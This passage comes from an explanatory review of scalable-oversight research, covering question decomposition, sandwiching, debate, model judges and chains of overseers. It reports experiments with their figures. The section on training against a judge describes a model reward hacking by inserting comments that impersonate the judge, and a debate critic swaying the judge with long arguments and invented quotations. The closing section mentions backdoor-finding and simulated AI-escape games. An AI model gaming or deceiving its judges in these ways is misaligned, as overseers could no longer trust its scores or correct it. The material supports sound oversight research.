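| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answer changes after a mistake in one step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

With example questions but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7 per cent right. Using fresh contexts therefore kept only about a third of the accuracy that chain of thought added, but it made the final answer depend much more on the written steps. With chain of thought, when the researchers put a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there, it still gave its original answer nine times in ten.

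Answering subquestions in fresh contexts also made the model somewhat less likely to favor an answer the user suggested. If the user says "I think the correct answer is B", a copy asked only when a band formed does not receive that remark. The final call still includes the original question with the remark, which may be why the remark still had some effect.

No person or weaker model checked any steps in this experiment, so it tested a condition for supervision rather than supervision itself. It measured how closely the final answer follows the subanswers. When the final answer follows them more closely, a supervisor gains more by finding a wrong subanswer, but one she misses does more damage. Some subquestions also made no sense to a copy of the model that hadn't seen the original question.

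### A supervisor who already knows the answer

Ought, which was by then building its research assistant Elicit, brought a person back into the process. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer improves a program made up of many language model calls. The developer runs it on questions with known answers, traces each failure to the step that caused it, improves or splits that step, and tries again.

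| Task | Before | After | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this medical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Which groups did the trial compare? | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| How many participants kept to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |

On a fourth kind of task, questions about papers on language processing, accuracy rose from 38 to 69 per cent.

Seeing the separate steps made failures much easier to diagnose. The original program was designed to pick the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answer from it. When asked how many participants kept to the treatment, it wrongly reported 51 times that the paper didn't mention this. It had picked the wrong paragraph every time, so the developers could concentrate on that step.

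The splits that helped weren't always the ones people expected to help. For placebos, nearly all the improvement came from a crude split that asked the same question of every paragraph. Little came from the split that copied the developers' own way of reading a trial, which listed the groups of participants and asked whether any looked like a placebo group. A simple keyword search scored 94 per cent on whether there was a placebo, but it could describe the placebo only 10 per cent of the time.

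People supervised the program before anyone relied on it, and Reppert and colleagues point out that these people always had the correct answers. The work suggests that a tree of small steps is easier to debug than a single answer. On the transport question, the developer would have no answer key for identifying which runs had failed.

### A million steps without a mistake

The most striking result on accuracy comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In 2025 tests, the best reasoning models usually failed beyond five or six disks when they wrote out all the moves by themselves.

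*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move in a disk puzzle. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The reply must give the next move and the new position, which goes into the next prompt. The system collects replies for each move until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair them.

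The run's accuracy comes mostly from requiring a lead of three votes. Suppose each reply is wrong one time in a thousand and, in the worst case, all wrong replies agree. With a required lead of k votes, the wrong move wins with probability about (1/1,000)^k. With a lead of two, about one move in a million is wrong, so a run of this length would fail about 65 per cent of the time. With a lead of three, about one move in a billion is wrong, and the run would fail about one time in a thousand. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. In the actual run, all 1,048,575 moves were right.

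Voting is practical here because the pieces are so small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, with a 1 per cent chance of error on each move, only about one reply in 23,000 would get every move right. The whole task would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as it does with one move per call, according to the formula Meyerson and colleagues derive.

Shared mistakes, which voting can't correct, were rare but did occur. In a sample of 10,000 moves, two separate runs never went wrong on the same move. Over the full million moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The rule about discarding replies helped most with these mistakes. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 per cent of the time, usually because the model got stuck in a loop of confused reasoning.

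The puzzle is also about as favourable to splitting as a task can be. Every prompt contained a correct strategy, so the model never had to work out how to divide the problem. The position of the 20 disks is short and contains everything the next call needs, so no context is lost. Each step has exactly one right move, so votes are easy to count. The calls resemble the overseers who pass along a Turing machine's tape, and a few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle.

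Meyerson and colleagues accept most of this. They distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and say they tested only the first. In preliminary work, they also had models propose ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers and vote on the proposals, and they call the results promising. They expect tiny steps to make systems easier to audit and to make it harder for copies of a model to work together on something harmful. No supervisor took part in the experiment, so it provides no evidence about either expected benefit.

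### Inputs too long to read at once

Recursive language models plan the split themselves. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it into the model's prompt. The model receives only the text's length and a short extract. It writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, calls other models on the pieces and stores the results as further variables. The stored text works much like the pointers in strong HCH, since it lets a model refer to a text far longer than it could read.

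In the main experiments, GPT-5 split the questions and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the subquestions. In one task, OOLONG, the model gets a long list of questions and must count, for example, how many are about abbreviations. To do this, it has to classify nearly every entry. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all pairs of entries that meet some condition. The table shows each method's score out of 100, with the average cost per question where known.

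| Method | Questions about code | Research across 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24 ($0.13) | 0 (too long to read) | 44 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Summarising while reading | 58 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| A coding agent, OpenCode, with the text in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Text as a variable, no calls to other models | 58 ($0.18) | 88 ($0.44) | 36 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
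| The same, with one level of calls | 62 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56 ($0.43) | 58 ($0.33) |
| The same, with up to three levels | 58 ($0.15) | 92 ($0.51) | 58 ($0.51) | 76 ($0.39) |

Comparing no calls with one level of calls isolates the effect of splitting. On the first two tasks, most of the improvement over GPT-5 alone came from storing the text outside the prompt, and splitting added only three or four points. On the two OOLONG tasks, splitting added 20 and 14 points. In these tasks, each entry can be classified by itself and a program can add up the results exactly. The samples were small, with 50 questions for OOLONG and 20 for OOLONG-Pairs.

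Deeper trees helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, but they could hurt a weaker model. When Qwen3-Coder, an open model, both split and answered the questions, its score on questions about code fell from 66 with no calls to 56, 54 and 44 with one, two and three levels of calls. It often made syntax errors in the code it wrote, and every extra level gave it more chances to make them.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found the same pattern with two other open models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG when it read the text directly, 60 with one level of calls and 55 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0 to 42.1 with one level and fell back to 33.7 with two. The zero is misleading because the model had often found the right answer but put it in a long explanation that the scoring program rejected. Wang ran only 20 questions per condition, once each.

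The slowdown was much larger than any uncertainty in the scores. On the simple task of finding one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds by itself, 89.3 seconds with one level of calls and 344.5 seconds with two. It also got fewer answers right with each added level.

Later systems gave the copies more resources. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) tested a design that sends each piece to a full agent with its own files, tools and ability to plan. With GPT-5 throughout, the design scored 81.4 per cent on a larger version of OOLONG, compared with 71.8 per cent for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 89.8 per cent. Yang and colleagues, who proved that recursion can reach EXP, also trained a language model to solve satisfiability problems by calling itself. The model handled long problems better, even though each call read only a little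 text.

The most useful figures for amplification in *Recursive Language Models* may be those on how well the model splits a problem on its own. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 problems with many interdependent parts, then added hints about how to divide them.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Splitting without hints | Splitting with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
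| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse when it had to work out how to split the problem itself than when it just answered. With hints, it did slightly better than when it just answered. So useful splits existed in every subject, as the decomposition claim requires, but a capable model didn't reliably find them. This is consistent with Hubinger's theorems, which show only that some suitable strategy for the overseer exists.

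Training can make a model better at splitting questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of a larger model working on unrelated tasks, and its scores rose by a median of 28 per cent. The training focused on how to split a question and largely not on how to answer the pieces. This result fits the expectation from 2018 that splitting would be easier to learn than answering, although here the training examples came from another model.

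None of these experiments tests oversight. In most of the GPT-5 runs, the stronger model split the questions and a weaker one answered, which is the reverse of what a supervisor would face. The researchers also knew the correct answers and counted how many the system got right.

### What gets lost between the pieces

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates error into three parts to explain when splitting should raise accuracy. A model makes more mistakes as its input gets longer, and splitting reduces those. But splitting adds mistakes when one piece can't be understood without another, and when the results are put together. In the transport example, the passenger forecast in chapter 2 may depend on the tunnel in chapter 9 opening on time, and a copy that reads only chapter 2 has no information about the tunnel's delay.

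Models also become less accurate as a long task goes on, partly because mistakes already in the text make further mistakes more likely, according to evidence cited in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026). A fresh copy of the model starts without those mistakes, but it also lacks anything else left out of the summary it was given.

If later models get better at reading long texts, splitting questions should improve accuracy less, and Kimi K2's results may be an early example of this. Splitting would then be worthwhile only if it helps supervisors.

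In one of Wang's examples, DeepSeek lost the context completely. Its task was to find a "magic number" hidden in a long text, but after two levels of calls it answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and had nothing to do with the text.

The obvious remedy is to tell each copy more, but *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) notes that this repeats the same information in many contexts, which uses up some of the saving. How much a copy needs to be told depends on the task. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that splitting tends to help when the parts of a task have only a few links between them, while a single agent often does better when they are tightly connected. The engineer with the laser said something similar about human teams.

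Losses at the last stage, when the answers are combined, are the most troublesome for a supervisor. In *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini split 82 questions about databases into 258 subquestions, and human reviewers judged 250 of them relevant and logically correct. But valid subquestions could be incomplete, in the wrong order or combined at the wrong level. For example, if someone asks for the busiest stop on each bus line, the model might correctly find how many people use every stop, but return the busiest stop in the whole city in the final step.

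A person who approved or rejected these subquestions one at a time would have approved 97 per cent of them and learned little about whether the final answer was right. Judges in Ought's film-review study had the same trouble when an argument was missing a key piece. Press and colleagues, cited by Reppert and colleagues, had earlier found that when the models of 2022 answered every subquestion correctly, they still got about 40 per cent of the full questions wrong.

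### People who judge the pieces

There is some evidence that people can check the pieces themselves. In *FineVerify* (2026), a model splits a search question into separate requirements and checks whether the evidence shows that a proposed answer meets each one. Human reviewers found that 59 of 60 sampled splits kept all the requirements of the original question without error. They also agreed with 256 of the model's 266 verdicts on single requirements. However, the reviewers were checking the method after the fact, not supervising a model stronger than themselves.

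Splitting a question may also show a supervisor where a model lacks knowledge. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that subquestions didn't supply facts a model had never learned, but made the model more likely to admit that it didn't know. This would help in cases like the factoring example, where copies of X answered confidently without knowing.

People can also supply judgements instead of checking them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that turns a vague request into a branching series of small decisions, so that someone without expert knowledge can steer a stronger model. The person's choices can also serve as rewards for training. This approach suits the parts of the transport question that depend on values, such as how much construction noise is acceptable, but it is less useful for judging whether the tunnel is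 safe.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of splitting questions with human supervisors. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question, answered the parts and gave its confidence in each answer. People recruited online then answered the parts where its confidence was below 80 per cent, and could overrule its answers to the others. The model then combined the answers into one.

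| Task | Change from people working without help (points) |
|---|---|
| Questions about long stories and articles (QuALITY) | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Factual questions that need a search (FACTS Search) | +10 |
| Three tests of spotting deception | 0 on each |

The gains are hard to interpret because the model contributed many of the subanswers and wrote the final answer. When a team beats unaided people, the reason may be the model's help rather than the splitting. The samples were also small. The rule for choosing questions gives about 30 questions each for QuALITY and FACTS Search, 15 for Humanity's Last Exam and 10 for each deception test.

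The zeros matter more for oversight, because spotting deception is one of the main things people want supervisors to do. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had split the conversations by topic, although the question was whether one of the speakers was being deceptive. Each person could then answer sensibly about a topic without considering the speaker's behaviour as a whole. Each test had only ten questions, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. A person might also have split the question better than GPT-5-mini did.

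Even with good subquestions, someone has to combine the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing protocols fall short on tasks that are hard to judge because the subtasks still call for judgement and no protocol can recombine answers that are uncertain and related to one another. Suppose a supervisor has ten signs that a model is being deceptive, each of which alone would raise her estimate from 50 to 60 per cent. Together they should raise it to about 98 per cent if they are independent, but only to 60 if they all come from the same odd turn of phrase. People who each saw only one sign couldn't tell her which case she was in.

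## Judges helped by models

Amplification requires the overseer, helped by copies of X, to judge better than she could alone and better than X could without her. Researchers can test this without running the training loop. They give people or weak models questions with known answers, let a stronger model help, and count how many of their judgments are right.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for such experiments called sandwiching, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had partly anticipated. The AI model sits between non-experts, who can't do the task well but try to do it with the model's help, and experts, who provide the standard against which researchers score the result. If the non-experts match the experts, and have good reason to trust their own answers, they have got reliable work out of a model they couldn't have checked unaided. For the transport question,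 members of the public could compare the two plans with a model's help, and engineers who had studied both plans for months could mark their answers.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. People talked to a language model before answering difficult questions, some of them from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. With this help, they were more accurate than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought some of the participants' tactics had contributed, such as asking for particular facts before an overall opinion, or putting each possible answer to the model as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. An overseer in amplification uses copies of X in much the same way.

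Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain. On the MMLU questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right than people who had one or none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm. But the result is consistent with people simply answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest.

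Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 per cent of the questions, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers the questions she knows and accepts the model's answers to the rest, she gets 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 76 per cent right. She beats the model without assessing its reasoning. If a later model correctly answers every question she knows, she will score no higher than the model by using this strategy.

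### Deferring to the model

To remove this advantage, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. The instructions included the tactics from 2022 and a warning that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

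People were right 55 per cent of the time before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards. They would have scored 75 per cent by copying the model's direct answers, and the shortfall was statistically significant. The model had got one of each person's questions wrong, 192 in all, and people answered 72 of these correctly. But they missed about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly, so they lost more by overruling the model than they gained.

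In 40 of the 72 successes, the person caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining several of its replies. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time after giving the wrong one earlier, so not all the successes were due to good questioning.

Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the two groups' improvements didn't differ significantly. The arguments made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer, and more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, so it needs a new test.

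In a second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could look things up online. One group also got advice from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but did no better overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Another experiment found the same rise in confidence without any gain in accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, such as supersonic passenger flight. In one condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, and the judge could question the model. Among 80 people, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.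 Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

These results are fairly typical of people working with AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them usually helped when the people were better than the AI and usually hurt when the AI was better, which is the case scalable oversight is meant for.

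For amplification, the comparison with the model alone matters most. If the questions to GPT-3.5 had been a round of training, X's accuracy would have fallen from 75 per cent to 71. The participants had only a short tutorial and spent about seven minutes on each question, so practised overseers might do better. Knowing which kinds of question X gets wrong might also help, because the participants knew only that it was sometimes wrong.

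Recchia and colleagues also tried something close to training H′, the model that imitates the overseer. They showed GPT-3.5 one of a participant's conversations, told it to use the same questioning strategy, and gave it 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75 per cent. They offered a bonus to anyone whose conversations raised this score by ten points, but nobody earned it. The best participant's conversations raised it to 84.9 per cent, though the best of nearly 200 results will be partly luck. A single example in a prompt is also a much weaker way to teach a strategy than training on thousands.

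### Critics and opponents

A model can also help by looking for faults. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues reported similar results for computer code in 2024. The models sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but were better critics.

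Debate gives the judge a critic whose task is to win. In Carro and colleagues' debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two statements over three rounds, and 92 people judged. Before the debate, 41.3 per cent chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6 per cent did. Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. The improvement is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

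The result is weaker than it looks, however. The debate group happened to start well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and its 53 right answers out of 92 are not significantly different from guessing or from the consultancy group's 39 out of 80. The average also combines two quite different groups. People who began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that no supersonic aircraft had ever flown reliably, improved from 20 to 44 per cent. People who began with a true belief improved from 62 to 70 per cent. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and neither change is significant on its own.

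In a further test, 89 people read a debate and then answered a related question that the debate hadn't covered. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was again not significantly better than guessing.

Combining judges' votes helped more than letting them discuss the debate. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When 127 people instead discussed the debate in small groups, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their confidence kept rising.

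### When the judge is a weaker model

Most training designs use another model as the judge because people are too slow. Carro and colleagues therefore showed the same debates to language models.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
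| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could add little. When the researchers prompted the models to adopt a true or a false belief about each topic, their starting accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly, but not GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. The smallest models may have been too weak to follow the arguments. Most of the models were right far more often than the people, both before and after the debate, so the title's contrast between people and weaker models is too simple.

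The same experiments give a reason to keep copies of a model apart. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some prompted with a true belief and some with a false one, had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Copies in the minority often switched to the majority's verdict, whether or not their own was right. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models, with different personas, improved from 58 to 64 per cent through discussion. Amplification already has copies of X answer separately, so discussion can't lead a copy to abandon a right answer.

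In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge. A strong model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 abstract puzzles, and a weaker one labelled each answer right or wrong. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden facts to reveal. In consultancy, the model that wrote the answer also defended it. In debate, a second copy of that model said whether it agreed with the answer and why, and the two then argued. No model had to defend a position it disagreed with.

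The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For each label, "right" and "wrong", they combined the share of answers deserving that label that the judge found with the share of the judge's uses of the label that were correct. They then averaged the two results. A judge that approved everything would score at most 50 out of 100, even if most answers were right. The next table gives scores for one pair of Qwen models on the programming problems. The model that wrote the answers has 122 billion parameters.

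| What the judge sees | 35-billion judge | 35-billion judge, simpler instructions | 122-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| The answer and its author's defence | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| The answer and a critic's first message | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| A full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

Only the critic's first message helped the judge. The benefit depended heavily on the judge. Debate beat consultancy by 14 points when the judge had the original instructions, by about 7 with simpler ones, and by only 3 when the judge was as strong as the debaters. Debate scores hardly changed, so the gap narrowed because the judge did better without a critic. Giving the judge a second answer with its own defence instead of a critic didn't help significantly.

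Across all five pairs of models, debate helped in three.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain of debate over consultancy | Judge did its own check, in consultancy | Judge did its own check, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 and 35 billion | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
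| gpt-oss, 120 and 20 billion | Programming | 1.4 points, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion, and Qwen3, 4 billion | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% | 53% |

(The last two columns cover a sample of the verdicts that turned out to be correct.)

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. It must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely reporting them. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Both conditions held in the other three pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

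An overseer in amplification could get this kind of help by using one subquestion to ask a fresh copy of X what is wrong with an answer. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, solving 60 to 74 per cent of the problems but judging 76 to 91 per cent of the answers correctly. A copy of X might therefore find faults in X's own answers, but the overseer would still have to check the copy's objections.

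### Training against a judge

A judge who is usually right about ordinary answers may be much less reliable once a model has been trained to maximise the judge's scores. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using scores from a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems by itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

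In the baseline, a model called Alice wrote a solution and the judge scored it. Alice's accuracy improved at first, then declined while the scores kept rising. Alice had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another reviewer, and by 60 per cent of the way through training, nearly every solution contained them. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

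In the debate version, the same model also trained as Bob, who wrote a short critique of each solution and gained whatever score Alice lost. The judge kept roughly its initial reliability for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held after its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 for the baseline. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap from the baseline. Avoiding the later decline probably matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

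Bob was a dishonest critic, however. Without a word limit, he soon won almost every debate by swaying the judge with long arguments. Kenton and colleagues limited him to between 50 and 150 words, which stopped this but also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think that without some restriction, training on debate will normally teach models to exploit the judge. Even with the limit, Bob picked at ambiguous wording in problems and rarely admitted that a solution was right, although he was instructed to. Against a judge that couldn't reason before answering, he invented quotations.

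The weakened judge benefited from an extra round in which Alice replied to Bob. With that round, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. The extra round did not help the normal judge.

In early tests, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic, so help for the judge may have to improve as fast as the model she judges. Amplification meets this requirement because the overseer's helpers are copies of the current X. Another side experiment rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, whatever it was. He made slow progress, although a version trained only to label solutions learned to do so accurately. A helper that can identify wrong answers can therefore still struggle to convince the judge.

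If X learns by imitating the team, it isn't scored on how well it impresses anyone, so training doesn't directly reward Alice's tricks. In approval-based amplification, copies of X help the overseer score X, and habits that win high scores could also appear in that help. Kenton and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, because the judge in their baseline had no helpers.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

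Kenton and colleagues needed the answers to tell that Alice's accuracy was falling. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to measure accuracy when no single person knows the answers but each specialist can recognise what belongs to their own field. A heart specialist, for instance, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the illness is.

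Suppose a model has to explain why each of a thousand trains ran late, and the possible causes are the tunnel, the signals, the train and staffing. Four engineers each know one of these areas. For each delay, the researchers pick one engineer at random and ask whether the cause lay in her area. If she says no, they note whether the model had named that area as the cause.

A correct explanation never names an area that the engineer has rightly ruled out. A wrong one does so a third of the time, because the engineer is equally likely to have ruled out any of the three wrong causes. If the model names a ruled-out cause in 10 per cent of cases, it must therefore be wrong in about 30 per cent and right in 70. With K possible answers, and a share q of cases in which the model avoids the ruled-out one, the estimate is

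accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With K = 4 and q = 0.9, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Ruling out one answer provides less information than naming the right one, so the method needs more labels. To be as precise as n ordinary labels, it needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) labels, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the model's true accuracy. That is nearly four times as many in the train example, and 71 times as many with 16 possible answers and a model that is right 20 per cent of the time.

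GPT-5-nano answered 92.7 per cent of one set of medical exam questions correctly, according to the full answer key. Estimates from 300 ruled-out answers averaged the same figure over three runs. The method did much worse when a model had to sort a small set of Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The model's accuracy was 19 per cent when measured with ordinary labels and 11 per cent when estimated from ruled-out answers, with a typical error of about 16 points. Combining both kinds of label gave steadier estimates. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining several model calls, and the combinations it found beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

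The researchers simulated the specialists by generating rulings from the answer keys, so the specialists were never mistaken or unsure, and their fields never overlapped. The method also requires a fixed list of answers that divides neatly among specialists, and the question of whether a tunnel is safe has no such list.

Yin and colleagues contrast their approach with amplification because theirs divides up the supervision and leaves the task whole. The two could still be combined. An overseer needs to know how often X is wrong on each kind of subquestion, since small error rates add up over a large tree. Specialists could estimate those rates where nobody knows the full answers, but the estimates would be averages and wouldn't tell her whether to believe X about one particular delay.

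### Chains of overseers

Each judge in these experiments supervised a model at most moderately stronger than itself. To supervise a far stronger model, developers might use a chain in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to supervise the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calculates how often such a chain would succeed.

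They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it, and rate both sides by Elo, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer wins half its games when the ratings are equal, and one in eleven when it is rated 400 points lower. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues measured how skill in each game rises with this rating. They allowed for a level below which a model can't play at all, and one above which more ability no longer helps.

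A chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Shorter steps make each game easier for the overseer but add more games to win. Suppose that overseers have a 400-point advantage in some game over opponents with the same general rating, and that skill on both sides rises point for point with general rating. An overseer then has an even chance against a model whose general rating is 400 points higher. With one model halfway between them, the overseer wins each game 76 per cent of the time, and the chain succeeds 58 per cent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chain succeeds 52 per cent of the time.

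If overseers have no advantage at equal ability, adding a second step to the chain lowers the chance of success from 9 per cent to 6 per cent. Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best in such games, however wide the gap in ability.

They applied the calculation to four games, choosing the best number of steps for each. At a general gap of 400 points, the chain succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a party game about spotting a hidden traitor), 10.0 per cent in finding a backdoor in computer code, and 9.4 per cent in a simulated AI escape. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

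Debate leads mostly because of its rules. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, and the calculated rate levels off near 50 per cent as the gap grows, so 51.7 per cent is barely better than guessing. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The evidence for debate is also limited, with only 20 questions from each of four collections. In three of those collections, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters did not, which is a good sign for oversight. The fourth showed little change with stronger judges or stronger debaters.

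Engels and colleagues had models play single games and multiplied the results instead of running the full chains. This assumes that success at one step doesn't depend on the others. The strongest and weakest models on their list were 274 points apart, so a gap of 400 lies outside the range they tested. The models also acted as opponents only because their prompts told them to.

The rounds of amplification form a chain too, but the overseer leads the supervision in every round instead of handing it to the previous model. When X learns by imitation, it is also trained only to match the team that supervises it, which should keep the capability gap in each round small. That depends on the team being better than X alone, and the people who questioned GPT-3.5 were not better than GPT-3.5 alone.
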